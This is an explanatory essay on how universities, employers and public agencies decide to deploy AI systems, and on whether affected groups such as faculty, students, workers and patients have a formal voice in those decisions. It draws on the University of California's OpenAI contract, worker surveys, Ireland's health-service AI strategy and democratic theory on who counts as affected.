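# Giving Affected Groups a Voice in Decisions About AI Deployment

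## How institutions decide to adopt AI, and what a formal voice is

Universities, employers and public agencies use AI systems to tutor and grade students, screen job applicants, schedule and monitor staff, and flag benefit claims for review. Most buy these systems from outside suppliers. Deployment means putting a system into use in an organisation, as distinct from building it. The people who decide on deployment are mostly managers, who answer to a board, an owner or an elected official.

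The affected group is everyone whose work, study, treatment or opportunities the system changes. It includes people who may never open the software, such as a student whose essay an AI detector flags or a warehouse worker whose pace a program tracks. Often, managers are not required to give these people a part in the decision.

The question of whether affected groups should have a say in decisions, and what kind, is older than AI. Unions have negotiated over new machinery for more than a century. Some European countries let elected employee committees delay certain kinds of workplace technology, and in the 1960s American planners and residents fought over how much say residents should have in rebuilding their neighbourhoods. Where these arrangements work, they give people a formal voice, which is a right, guaranteed by a rule, to influence a decision before it is made.

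### The steps of a deployment decision

Several offices usually make the decision to adopt an AI system in stages over months. Someone defines a need, purchasing staff choose a supplier and sign a contract, technicians configure the product, managers write rules for its use, and the organisation rolls it out. Someone may then monitor the system, and when the contract ends, someone renews it or withdraws the system. A group that influences one of these steps may have no influence over the next.

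Senior managers or department heads normally define the need, sometimes after a supplier's demonstration has suggested it. Outsiders easily miss this step because it leaves few written records. But once a university's leaders have concluded that every student needs a chatbot, they no longer consider whether to buy one, only which one and at what price.

Purchasing officers and lawyers handle procurement, the process by which an institution chooses a supplier and signs a contract. Information-security staff usually do a check as well. In January 2025, the chief procurement officer of California State University (Cal State) signed a $17 million contract with OpenAI on behalf of the trustees. The student columnist DeHoyos wrote in *A dirty secret in disguise* that this happened "without faculty consent". It was a no-bid contract, meaning no other supplier competed for it, according to Faisal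 (2026) in *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex*. Such a contract sets what the supplier may do with users' data, who pays when something goes wrong, how long the commitment lasts and how the buyer can get out. Purchasing officers have a decent reason to keep the talks closed, since a supplier has little reason to lower its price once it knows the buyer has publicly committed. But they also tend to give more scrutiny to more expensive contracts, even though cost is a poor guide to how many people a system will affect.

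Configuration looks technical, and technicians generally handle it with the supplier's help. They choose which features to switch on, what data the system can reach, what score triggers a flag and who sees the flag. In algorithmic management (the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers), these settings can matter more than the choice of product. The same program can be set to send a worker a private weekly summary or her supervisor an automatic warning.

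Rules of use determine who may or must use the system, and for what. Managers write most of them, but suppliers also influence them. According to UC Procurement's *OpenAI* (2024), a 2024 agreement with OpenAI required the University of California to issue terms of use to everyone who used the service. In universities, individual instructors also set rules for their own courses.

An institution can roll out an AI tool with a single email. In September 2026, the chief information officer of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) wrote to the whole campus that students now had free access to an upgraded Google plan, with Google's Gemini assistant built into their documents, slides and spreadsheets, according to *UCLA expands student AI tool access, prompting responsible use, learning concerns* (2026) in the Daily Bruin, the student newspaper. Because this kind of upgrade adds AI to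 software that students already have, it can pass through procurement without anyone outside the technology office seeing a new purchase.

The office that bought the system usually monitors it, and affected groups tend to get involved at this stage, by complaining. In October 2025 the University of California's campuses were rolling out security software that watches computers for signs of intrusion. Installation had already begun when the university's president took questions about it at a faculty assembly. The UC Academic Senate's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) record the president's answer that the university had to balance privacy against security risk.

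When a contract ends, the executives who signed it normally decide whether to renew it. LAist reported that Cal State renewed its contract with OpenAI for three years at $13 million a year, with an option to cancel each year on advance notice, and expanded access from 500,000 to 675,000 users.

That option to cancel makes the renewal legally easy to reverse. Roll-out is harder to undo in practice, because instructors redesign assignments around the tool, departments move data into it, and managers may have let go the staff who did the work before. Users also come to value what they have. Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) describes a master's student at the Long Beach campus who is grateful for features that the free version of ChatGPT lacks, even though she has mixed feelings about AI. Cal State's larger renewal is therefore equally consistent with lock-in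 and with user satisfaction. Signing is hard to reverse during the contract's term, because the institution usually owes the money whether or not anybody uses the product. Settings and rules of use are easy to change at any time, provided that someone with authority is paying attention.

This suggests that affected groups should be involved early, before an institution signs a contract. But as David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), people can easily change a technology early on but cannot foresee its effects, and by the time they see the effects, change has become expensive. Affected groups consulted before procurement are guessing, much as the managers are. Their early input is worth most when they can also speak again after some months of use, before the contract is renewed.

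### Five degrees of influence

Rules that give people a say in such decisions differ in how strongly they bind the decision-maker. Most of the rules people have proposed or tried fall into one of five levels.

| Degree | What the affected group can do | What happens if management disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Learn of a planned system before its use begins, with no right to reply | Management goes ahead |
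| Consultation | Put its views to management before the decision | Management must listen and may then disregard what it heard |
| Collective bargaining | Negotiate through a union for an enforceable contract | The two sides keep talking, or turn to mediation, arbitration or a strike; in some places management may act alone once talks have failed |
| Co-determination | Withhold agreement through elected representatives | Management may not act until the representatives agree or a neutral body decides |
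| Community control | Decide for itself, or through a body answerable to it | Management's view does not settle the matter |

Scales like this one descend from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 article "A Ladder of Citizen Participation". Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a programme to rebuild poor urban districts, and had watched officials claim that residents were participating while the officials made every decision. Her ladder has eight rungs. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, in which an authority uses meetings to engineer support or to correct residents' attitudes; she called these non-participation. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which she called tokenism. Placation means giving a few residents seats on a board that can outvote them. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control, which she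 called degrees of citizen power.

Notice and consultation match the rungs Arnstein called informing and consultation, both of which she counted as tokenism when an authority offered nothing further. Collective bargaining resembles partnership, since each side has to deal with the other under rules that neither can change alone. Co-determination is closer to delegated power, the rung where she placed arrangements that let citizens veto a plan if negotiation fails. Placation, another of her rungs, is a risk with AI advisory committees, which can include members from every affected group but have no power to make binding decisions.

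Arnstein granted that the ladder simplifies and that a real programme might need far more rungs, and the five degrees simplify too. Strictly, notice is not a voice, because it gives nobody standing to influence a decision, but it is on the scale because no other degree works without it. The degrees are ranked by what a rule guarantees, so a union with a credible strike threat may get more out of bargaining than a timid employee committee gets out of a veto. A higher degree is not automatically better, since the same staff might reasonably want only notice of a new spam filter but a veto over software that recommends dismissals.

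### Informal influence, exit and appeal

People without a formal voice can still influence a deployment by petitioning, talking to reporters or speaking privately to a dean, and sometimes this works better than a committee would. But informal influence depends on the decision-maker's goodwill or embarrassment. It also tends to favour people who already have access. A well-known professor, for example, can reach the chief information officer much more easily than a cleaner can.

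They can also leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between quitting an organisation (exit) and trying to change it from within (voice). Exit puts pressure on an employer who is short of staff, but it does little for a third-year student whose credits will not transfer, and nothing for someone who claims benefits from the only agency that pays them.

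Individual appeals come after the institution has decided to use an AI system. A student may contest a grade, or an applicant may ask for a person to review an automated rejection. A successful appeal corrects one result but leaves the system in place for everybody else. Appeals can expose a bad system over time if somebody counts them, but the appellant has no say over whether the institution should use it.

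Opting out is a partial form of exit, and managers often offer it in place of a voice. It lets people avoid using an AI tool themselves, but it does not stop other people's use of the tool from changing their jobs, which is the more common complaint among teachers.

### The University of California's agreement with OpenAI

On 19 November 2026 the University of California (UC), a public system of ten campuses, announced a systemwide agreement with OpenAI. It runs from 1 December 2026 to 1 December 2027 and costs $1.2 million a year, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). By Faisal's figures, it covers more than 300,000 students and 265,000 faculty and staff, but not the university's hospitals and clinics. The students and employees it covers get ChatGPT Edu and the coding tool Codex free. More advanced models require paid credits,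 at a 20% discount, and UC can still use other suppliers.

The price comes to roughly two dollars a person. The total was small, but the purchase reached more people than almost any other the university could make. Under the 2024 agreement, campuses bought their own licences; at UC Davis a seat cost a staff or faculty member's department $144 a year, and students could not get one. As recently as September, *CSU went all-in on AI* (Farzan, 2026) reported that UC had no single systemwide AI product and no mandatory AI protocols.

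The Academic Senate is the faculty body with authority over courses and degrees at UC, and the Academic Council is its executive arm. When either body learned of the purchase is disputed. The fullest chronology comes from a Korean news report, *캘리포니아대 교수진, 12월 발효 앞둔 오픈AI 챗GPT 계약에 “현명하지 않다” 반발* (송, 2026). In September administrators proposed to the Regents, the university's governing board, that the whole system adopt tools from OpenAI or Anthropic, and an update from the president's office reportedly included a commitment to consult the Senate before signing. The Council says it learned of the pending OpenAI contract on 21 October.

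On 30 October the Council's chair, Susannah Scott, wrote to UC's president, James Milliken, that the Council had questions about data privacy, intellectual property and student learning, and wanted the purchase delayed. She said it did not oppose AI or the plan to give researchers access to it. Scott asked that the Senate be able to give its views before the contract became final, and that campuses wait to deploy ChatGPT for academic purposes until faculty had advised on how to limit AI in courses. According to The College Fix's *UC will pay $1.2M a year to give students access to ChatGPT* (2026), she also warned that giving everyone a free tool could look like an "endorsement" of AI use "in all courses".

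The university did not delay, and on 20 November, the day after the announcement, Scott sent Milliken a second letter. She wrote that the Senate had learned of the final decision one hour before the public did. She added that faculty disagreed about the merits of the deal but were "united in our concern about the decision-making process", and that questions about deployment on the campuses remained open.

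UC's spokesperson said instead that administrators had discussed an OpenAI partnership with Senate leaders and other faculty since the spring and had found their comments helpful. Both accounts can be true. Administrators could have discussed a possible partnership in April and still presented a specific contract without warning in October, and only the contract had terms that anyone could object to. Van Williams, the chief information officer, had told Scott by email in October that he was in a hurry because the negotiating window was a chance to lower costs, strengthen data protections and extend access to staff who could not buy licences themselves. Milliken, the president, added that the chancellors, who run the campuses, all backed the decision, which shows that he thought he needed their agreement.

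The university has a fair point about equal access. Its spokesperson said that students' access to AI tools was uneven and that the agreement would narrow the gap. The student member of the Regents made the same case, saying that some students pay for premium models while others use free ones. Part of the gap will remain, because credits for advanced models cost money.

The sharpest disagreement is over voluntary use. Milliken said that providing a tool neither obliges anyone to use it nor sets academic policy, and instructors may still ban it from their courses. 송 reports that Greg Leazer, who teaches information studies at UCLA, called the purchase a major new academic policy disguised as procurement. Milliken is right about the formal position, but an instructor who bans AI now does so at a university that has given the tool to every student in the class, and the right to abstain doesn't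 change that. It is less clear how much the purchase changes in practice. In a Lumina Foundation-Gallup survey in April, 57% of college students said they used AI for coursework at least weekly, so many UC students had a chatbot before the university bought them one.

The Senate's influence varied greatly from step to step. Administrators defined the need, and any influence faculty had on it during the spring conversations was informal. In procurement, the Senate got something between notice and consultation. It knew of the contract 29 days before the announcement and put its views in writing, but the president went ahead anyway. The commitment to consult appeared in an administrative update, which is weaker than a rule. The contract settled much of what matters in configuration, such as barring OpenAI from using UC data to improve its technology, so the Senate could have no more influence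 over those terms than it had over the signing.

By contrast, faculty have something close to community control over the rules for classroom use. But students and staff, who are most of the people the deal covers, have no vote in the Senate.

The Senate was also at a disadvantage because it moved more slowly than the administration. It finalised the charge of its AI workgroup in October 2024, and the resulting report was in circulation by January 2026. The UC Academic Senate (2026) then expected system and campus committees to consider the recommendations before it worked with the administration to carry them out. Administrators went from a proposal before the Regents to a signed contract in about two months. Faculty bodies elsewhere have similar complaints, which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) has gathered in a survey. But slow deliberation is a real drawback of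 shared governance, the division of authority in a university among its board, administration, faculty and sometimes students, because a supplier's offer may expire in less than fifteen months.

One response is to give the Senate a right it can exercise in the time a contract negotiation allows. On 22 October, a day after the Council learned of the contract, the University of California Faculty Association's *AI, Overwork, and Shared Governance* (2026) declared that AI should fall under Senate authority, which would be community control by the faculty. At a minimum, the association, which is separate from the Senate, wanted Senate committees to see every proposed technology purchase that could affect the university's academic mission and have an opportunity to comment. This would be consultation, and Milliken could still have signed the contract.

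The university has yet to roll out the tool, monitor its use and decide whether to renew the contract. It has said it will keep working with the Senate as it carries out the agreement, but this promise is general and carries no penalty if broken. The contract extends the 2024 arrangement for only one year (Melhado, 2026, *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT*), so administrators must decide by December 2027 whether to renew it. The Senate will then have a year of classroom experience to support its arguments, which it lacked in October, and more than half a million people will have had the tool for that year.

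## Whether the people affected now lack a formal voice

The complaint that affected people have no say can mean that nobody asks them, that they have no right to be asked, or that their answer cannot change the decision. Each of these can be true without the others. For example, an employer with no duty to consult anyone may ask the whole staff about a plan and drop it in response. The University of California's Academic Senate objected to the OpenAI contract in writing but did not prevail, and people who want a formal voice for affected groups often treat such cases as typical.

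The evidence that American workers lack a formal voice is strongest for their right to be heard, because most have no union that could demand a hearing. The evidence that employers don't ask workers for their views is weaker, since more than a third of workers report at least some influence over new technology. There is little evidence beyond individual cases on whether workers' answers change anything.

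### The evidence each claim needs

Surveys can establish whether institutions consult people, provided the questions are specific. A good question would be about a particular system, and whether the employer or university sought the respondent's views before committing to it. It would also cover consultation with representatives, because a nurse may not know about a meeting that her union attended. Questions about "influence" are a poor substitute, because someone whom management consulted and then ignored may reasonably answer that she had none.

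Researchers have to read statutes, union contracts and university bylaws to find out whether people have a right to be asked. Surveys are less useful because many people don't know their rights, or mistake a considerate manager's habit of asking them for an entitlement. But counting the people who have a union or a works council (a committee elected by all employees of a workplace, with rights set by statute) gives a rough upper limit on how many could exercise a right through one.

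Rules also partly determine whether an answer can change the decision. If management may lawfully go ahead over any objection, the affected group cannot block a system, though it may still persuade managers. Measuring how often that happens would require comparing plans before and after consultation in many organisations. Successes are hard to find, since a university that decides against a chatbot after talking to its faculty has little reason to announce it. The published disputes may therefore make consultation look weaker than it is.

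### The AAUP's survey of faculty

The most direct figures on universities come from the AAUP's *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (2025). In December 2024, an AAUP committee emailed a survey to 5,000 randomly selected active members, and about 500 people on nearly 200 campuses replied. Of these, 90% said their institutions had introduced AI initiatives in teaching, research, learning or work, and 71% said administrators overwhelmingly led the decisions and initiatives. Some respondents described administrators subscribing to tools for students, such as the writing assistant Grammarly, without involving faculty or students.

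The committee drew its sample at random, so it didn't hand-pick critics. With 500 replies, chance would move the 71% figure by only about four points either way. Non-response is a much bigger problem. Nine in ten of the people invited did not answer, and those who did were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, or angrier about it. AAUP members also differ from other academics. The association exists partly to defend faculty authority, so people who join it are likely to notice when administrators act alone. The committee cautioned that the results may not represent its members or academic workers in general.

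The sample also averages two or three people per campus, so the 71% is a share of respondents and cannot be converted into a share of universities.

The survey's wording would be a problem even with a perfect sample. A respondent could truthfully say that administrators led a decision whether they had consulted everybody or nobody. The committee concluded that many institutions have no meaningful shared governance of technology. The written answers support this for some campuses, but a survey of members' impressions cannot establish what the bylaws provide. For example, the AAUP recommends elected oversight committees without a count of how many campuses already have one.

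The survey may also understate the problem, because people are unlikely to report being left out of a decision they don't know anyone made. Only 15% of respondents said they had to use AI, but about 81% had to use systems such as Canvas, which manages courses, or Google's office software. These contain predictive analytics even with AI "turned off", and the committee inferred that many academics may not realise they are using AI-enabled tools.

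Some of the report's other figures need careful reading because they differ between passages. In one passage, 76% of respondents say that AI has made enthusiasm for the job at least somewhat worse, while in another, 38% say it has made it worse. For academic freedom, the two figures are 40% and 20%. Different cut-offs might explain the gaps, but the committee did not say so.

The survey is good evidence that the complaint extends well beyond a few notorious campuses, but it doesn't give a national rate and is now two years old. The committee collected the responses a month before Cal State signed its first contract with OpenAI.

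There is much less evidence about students. Large student surveys, such as the Lumina-Gallup poll, tend to cover use and attitudes, and reveal little about whether universities sought students' views before buying AI tools. The AAUP's examples of what happened to students come from faculty members, which makes them weaker evidence than students' own accounts.

### Surveys of workers

In 2026, the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, published *New Polling*, the results of a poll it conducted with David Binder Research. Of the people currently working, 7% said their employer had disclosed how or when AI was monitoring their work, and 70% said their employer had not. The poll also found that 94% thought workers should know.

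These figures cover notice, not whether employers asked for anyone's views. The 70% may also include people, possibly many, whose employers do no AI monitoring and so have nothing to disclose. In a separate national survey, Gallup's *Employees With Influence on Tech Adoption Are More Satisfied*, 42% of employees said that their employer or clients used technology to monitor details of their performance, 40% said they did not, and 17% were unsure. Gallup's question covered cameras, wearable devices and ordinary tracking software, so the share monitored by AI is probably lower than 42%.

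The 17% who were unsure may be better evidence that workers aren't told about monitoring. Some of them work under monitoring that nobody has explained to them, so they can't easily object to it.

The AFL-CIO also had a campaign to promote. It tested support for its own AI principles and announced the results as a mandate for them. *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead*, an article about polling on the same campaign, reports that 72% of voters want workers to have a voice in how employers implement AI. That figure is useful to politicians, but it doesn't show whether workers lack a voice now, because people can want a voice whether or not they already have one.

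Gallup's survey measures influence more directly. Gallup ran it in 2025 with two labour-market nonprofits and the Upjohn Institute, an employment research centre, using a nationally representative sample of more than 18,000 working adults. Asked about the adoption of new technology at work, 12% of employees said they had a lot of influence and 25% said they had some. Far more thought that they and their coworkers should have influence, with 29% saying a lot and 42% saying some. On technology, 55% had less influence than they believed they should, compared with 69% on pay and 48% on working conditions.

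So some employers do ask, but 37% is a generous estimate of how many workers have a voice in AI deployment. The question covered all new technology, so a mechanic who helped choose a diagnostic tablet would count. It also covered influence by any route, including a chat with a supervisor, so few of these people may have had a formal right to be consulted. Many may not have faced a decision about AI. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports a February Gallup survey of 23,717 people, in which 41% of American employees said their organisation had integrated AI to improve its practices. OECD surveys have asked more directly about consultation over AI, but only in a few countries and industries.

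The 55% figure, which the researchers call a voice gap, measures unmet demand, so a worker with no influence who wants none has no gap, and a worker with a strong legal right may still want more. Among people who are monitored a lot by technology, 61% want more influence over technology than they have, compared with 45% of those who are not monitored by it. Monitoring may make people want a say, or the employers who monitor most may listen least, and a single survey can't show which explanation is right. Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026) may eventually help, because more than 11,000 of its 17,000 respondents had also taken part the year before, which lets researchers follow the same workers over time.

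### How many workers have a representative

In the United States, employees get an enforceable say mainly through unions. The AFL-CIO, which some large unions don't belong to, represents nearly 15 million workers in 63 unions, according to SHRM's *AFL-CIO Launches Workers First Initiative on AI*. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that unions represented about 11% of wage and salary workers in 2024. The share was more than a third in government but only around 7% in private companies. The other 89% of workers generally have no body that could make an employer negotiate over software, and even where there is a union, the law limits which decisions an employer must bargain over.

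Works councils reach further in some European countries, but even in Germany, the country best known for them, most private-sector employees don't have one. German employees may elect a council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. The yearly employer survey by Germany's Institute for Employment Research has recently found councils in fewer than a tenth of eligible private workplaces. These workplaces tend to be large and employ roughly two in five of the workers.

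These figures cover only employees. Students, patients, job applicants and benefit claimants have no trade union or works council in those roles, however strongly an AI system affects them. Some belong to student unions or patient groups, whose rights vary by institution.

Having a union does not guarantee influence over technology either. Hertel-Fernandez and Kochan (2026) found that workers with union representation perceived more influence over their pay than non-union workers did, but reported larger voice gaps over new technologies. They attribute part of this to union workers wanting more input, perhaps because being in a union raises expectations. The mix of industries may also matter, since voice gaps of all kinds were largest in government, education, health care and social services, and American unions are strong in several of these. The 11% is an upper limit on the share of American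 workers who could use a union to influence an AI system, and the share who have done so is presumably much smaller.

### The Irish health service's AI strategy

A heavily unionised workforce can still be left out of the first step of a decision, as happened in Ireland's public health service, run by the Health Service Executive (HSE). In March 2026 the health minister launched AI for Care, a five-year national strategy for using AI in health and social care. It covers tools that read scans, plan patients' discharge from hospital and write up clinicians' notes. The healthcare unions complained at once. The Irish Times' *Health unions say HSE has ‘ploughed ahead’ with AI strategy* (2026) quotes Edward Mathews, acting chair of the unions' joint staff panel, who called the launch "a poor beginning to a complex journey".

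*Workers as well as employers need to feel AI benefit* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that in October Kevin Callinan, general secretary of the public-service union Fórsa, said none of the 30 organisations that had given input to the strategy represented workers.

The official account is vaguer but doesn't contradict this. In gov.ie's *Minister for Health publishes Ireland’s first national AI for Care Strategy*, the HSE's technology chief says the strategy was developed with the Department of Health, "patients and other stakeholders". Callinan's count would still be right if staff had contributed as individual experts or through professional bodies. In their own statement, published by SIPTU, one of the largest of them, the unions object to the lack of "adequate or any real engagement", so there could have been some contact. They also say they represent the vast majority of the country's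 healthcare workers. If so, the HSE could easily have reached its staff through the unions but made little use of that route.

The HSE and the department have answered that AI will be a tool for clinicians, will not replace them, and will give staff more time with patients. This may well be true, but it responds to a worry about jobs and does not address the complaint about consultation.

Health staff did have a chance to comment on a related document, Ireland's draft national guidance on the safe use of AI in health and social care. The Health Information and Quality Authority (HIQA), which sets standards for those services, wrote the draft with input from a steering group, a co-production working group, focus groups and interviews. HIQA's *Public consultation on draft National Guidance* then invited staff, patients, families and carers to comment over six weeks. HIQA published a report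 on how stakeholders had been involved with the final guidance.

The consultation on the guidance was apparently careful, but it concerned how to use AI safely. The strategy, which set out the uses the health service would pursue, came out about a week after comments on the guidance closed on 5 March. A radiographer could therefore comment on the safeguards for a scan-reading tool, but no union helped decide that such tools were a priority.

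The strategy is not a deployment, and most of the purchases have not yet been made, so the unions have lost less than UC's Senate did. They have asked for a meeting and to help design the systems. SIPTU has also demanded that the health service negotiate with unions before introducing any AI system that affects patient care, staffing, rosters or supervision. This is a demand for collective bargaining, which is a stronger right than consultation. The unions' first complaint was only that they had not been consulted.

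### Company AI councils and university task forces

Many employers would say that the people affected already have a formal voice through bodies the employers have set up. Large companies often have an AI council that reviews proposed uses, and universities have appointed task forces with faculty and sometimes student members. These bodies can influence decisions, particularly when they meet before procurement. How much voice they give the affected group depends on who chooses the members and what happens when members object.

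A typical company council consists of managers from the legal, security, technology and personnel departments. It may catch a dangerous product, but the rest of the staff have no voice in its decisions and often aren't told about them. If the company adds a few employees that it picks, it gets their opinions, which is useful, but they answer to the company and can't claim to speak for their colleagues. Employees get consultation in the full sense only if a rule requires the council to hear them before it decides, and co-determination only if their elected representatives can hold up the decision.

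Gallup's suggestions to employers include short staff surveys, employee groups and places for frontline workers on planning teams. All of these could raise the share of workers who report some influence, but an employer can cancel any of them when workers' views become inconvenient, unless a contract or law prevents it.

University task forces are mostly consultative. Members write recommendations, and the president or provost decides what to do with them. UC's Senate workgroup on AI was more independent than most because the faculty's own body set it up, but it too could only recommend. UC students have a stronger formal voice through a voting member on the Board of Regents, but that member has one vote among 26 and can use it only on matters that come before the board.

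## Who counts as affected

Company AI councils and university task forces consist of managers, professors and sometimes a student. They rarely include job applicants or next year's students. Whether leaving them out matters depends on who has a claim to a say. Political philosophers have debated this for decades, mostly about who should vote in a state's elections, and their arguments apply fairly well to hospitals and universities.

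### The all-affected principle

The usual starting point is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim in Justinian's Roman law code, that what touches all similarly must be approved by all. The modern version is usually traced to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl doubted that anyone would find a better general principle of inclusion, but he also listed some awkward results. The principle might give more votes to people who pay more tax. It might also extend the vote to foreigners, as a friend in Latin America had suggested, half seriously, when he said his people should vote in US elections because the results matter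 so much to them.

*The Principle of Affected Interests* (Fung, 2013) gives two reasons why people should have influence over decisions that affect them. Decision-makers may neglect the interests of people without such influence, and influence over what happens to you is part of running your own life.

In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), the philosopher Iris Marion Young tied justice to self-development, meaning people's chance to develop and use their abilities, and to self-determination, their chance to take part in deciding what they do and under what conditions. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), she argued that a democratic decision is legitimate only if the people it affects are included in making it. Warren (2024), in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, uses self-development and self-determination to narrow down which interests give someone a claim to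 be included. People have a claim when their schooling or security is at stake, but not when they can't get into a new film. By this standard, students have a claim to a say over a program that helps decide who passes a course, but probably not over one that suggests meeting times.

### The boundary problem

To apply the principle, somebody has to list the affected people before the decision. Philosophers call the difficulty of doing this the boundary problem. Suppose a hospital can afford either triage software, which ranks emergency patients by urgency, or two more nurses for its maternity ward. The software would change care only for emergency patients, and the nurses would change it only for maternity patients. So the hospital can't know which patients its decision affects until it has decided. The decision may also depend on which patients it asks, because the two groups could easily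 choose differently.

Goodin (2007) concluded in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* that it makes no sense to give the vote to the people a decision actually affects. His alternative was to count everyone whose position any of the available options could change. Both groups of patients would then have a say. But the hospital could also have considered a pay rise, a car park or closing the emergency department, and leaving these off the agenda was itself a decision with effects. Once everything that could have been on the agenda counts, almost everyone is possibly affected, and the principle would mean, Goodin wrote, "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Since nobody could run such a system, he proposed instead international law that would at least compensate people for what others' decisions do to them.

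Fung thinks it is too soon to give up. He imagines two neighbouring towns, each of which governs itself without affecting the other. One could build a power plant that poisons its neighbour, but the neighbour gains a claim on it only when it starts to make such decisions, and the boundary should move then. Goodin needed an enormous electorate because he wanted one that would never need redrawing, whereas Fung would redraw it as the effects change.

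Identifying who is affected is easier for an institution choosing one AI system than for a state. By the time of procurement, the institution is usually choosing between a few named products and buying none, so the list of people who might be affected is long but manageable. Control over the agenda is a problem earlier, when senior managers define the need and so decide which options others may discuss.

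It is also unclear how any list of members could be democratic, since a group can't vote on its own membership until it has members. In *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021) argue that a fair vote can be democratic even if a departing monarch wrote its rules. They would settle membership by asking what makes democracy valuable. If they are right, a works council election can be democratic even when a statute determines who votes.

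### Narrower versions and their costs

The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people who must obey the institution's rules. Stehr (2022) applies it to companies in *The Boundary Problem in Workplace Democracy* and concludes that employees are subject to a company's rules but customers aren't. An employment contract leaves a lot open, and the company fills the gaps by giving orders. A sales contract is specific, so the company can demand only the agreed price from a customer.

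The all-subjected principle produces a short, clear list, but it leaves out people whom the institution harms but does not command. Goodin's example is a fishing quota that binds only a country's own boats but affects foreign ones too. For companies, Stehr rejects the all-subjected principle and keeps the all-affected one. He accepts that the all-affected principle, applied consistently, supports replacing markets with democratic planning. Many readers will take that as a reason to reconsider the narrower principle.

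González-Ricoy and Magaña, in *The Demos of the Democratic Firm*, prefer the narrower all-subjected principle. They object that the all-affected principle would bring a firm's competitors into its governance, making decisions costlier and distorting competition. They also object that it ignores the difference between affecting people and giving them orders. They would combine the all-subjected principle with separate protections for outsiders, such as requirements of justice. But they address only who should have final authority over a firm, not who should advise it. Most ways of giving people a voice in AI deployment fall short of final authority, so a hospital could, without contradiction, give its nurses a veto over a triage tool and its patients only a hearing.

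Another way to fix the principle is to include everyone affected but give more say to people with more at stake. Fung and Gray call this reading of the principle more natural but harder to carry out. Parent-teacher associations already do something close to this, since parents and teachers can join and the rest of the neighbourhood normally can't.

Stakes are hard to measure. In his chapter in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, Goodin warns that people who report their own stakes will exaggerate them to get more votes. He defends one vote each in ordinary elections, arguing that a legislature handles so many matters that people's stakes roughly even out. An AI committee can't rely on this because it has only one job. It would have to compare a lecturer's workload with a student's privacy, and it is hard to imagine a measure that both would accept.

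In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss a proposal by Goodin and Tanasoca that partly avoids the need to measure how much each person is affected. Everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among decisions as they like. This discourages exaggeration, because someone who uses most of their voting power on a decision about a chatbot has less left for one about scheduling software. The scheme works less well when some voters are involved only briefly. A job applicant who deals with an employer once could use all their voting power on the hiring filter, while staff have to save some for later decisions.

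Warren worries instead that the public would see unequal votes as a sign of unequal worth. He would give everyone equal rights and expect people to use them mostly when their essential interests are at stake. His approach is simpler, but it only works for people who find out about the decision in time.

Fung's own version gives a person a claim on an organisation only if its decisions "regularly or deeply" affect that person's important interests. This excludes trivial and remote effects but still covers outsiders whom the organisation badly hurts. He leaves open which interests are important enough. Who has a claim also changes as the effects change, so people may gain theirs only once they are affected. If the organisation has already signed a three-year contract for an AI system by then, the first people the system harms will have had no say in buying it.

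### Four hard cases

The versions differ on who counts as affected in some cases. Four hypothetical examples are a filter that rejects most job applicants before anyone reads their applications, a hospital triage tool, a proctoring system that will watch next year's students through their webcams during exams, and a customer-service bot that replaces contractors.

| Case | Anyone possibly affected | People subject to the rules | Say in proportion to stake | Regular or deep effects |
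|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring filter | Staff, everyone who might apply, rival employers | Recruiters and other staff, but not applicants | Applicants have a large share together, though perhaps little each | Staff, and applicants for whom the job matters a great deal |
| Triage tool | Staff and anyone who might need the hospital | Staff; patients are doubtful | Seriously ill patients have the most | Staff and people likely to need emergency care |
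| Proctoring system | Instructors, current and future students, employers who rely on grades | Instructors and current students, including those about to graduate | Next year's students have the most | Instructors and students who will sit the exams |
| Customer-service bot | Contractors, staff, customers, competitors | Staff, and contractors if the company directs their work | Contractors have the most | Contractors, staff whose jobs change, perhaps frequent customers |

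Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, uses hiring as a case against the all-affected principle. The choice of a new assistant professor affects the candidates more than anyone, yet it would be absurd to let them take part in it. She is right about the appointment itself, because a candidate with a vote would vote for herself. But her example doesn't rule out giving people who may apply in future a say in how applications are filtered, since they share an interest in a filter that doesn't discard good applications for bad reasons.

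The filter also shows a gap in Fung's version, which applies to one organisation at a time. A rejection by one employer may do little harm. But if hundreds of employers use the same filter, it may reject the same person everywhere she applies. No single employer then affects her regularly or deeply, but the filter's supplier does, even though she has no dealings with it.

A hospital can't list next year's emergency patients, though it knows roughly where they live. On Stehr's reading, nurses are subject to the hospital's rules because they must follow its instructions about the triage tool, but patients are not, because they are free to leave. This is hard to accept when a patient has chest pain and the next hospital is an hour away. Patients with long-term illnesses are easier to find and will use the hospital regularly, but they may not be the people the tool misjudges.

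When a university decides on camera proctoring for exams, a literal subjection test gives a vote to a student who graduates in June but not to one who arrives in September and will be proctored. Jennifer Rubenstein, whose work Fung and Gray summarise, argues that the all-affected principle also has an "exclusive face", meaning that people a decision doesn't affect should have no influence over it. By that standard, the graduating student should have no say. But she may be the best available stand-in for the incoming student, since she has taken the university's exams and has little to gain.

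Valentini also objects to the subjection test, because a teacher can have authority over pupils' exams without the pupils helping to set them. But her argument appeals to the purpose of educating children, so it is weaker for university students, who are adults and whose bedrooms may be visible on a webcam.

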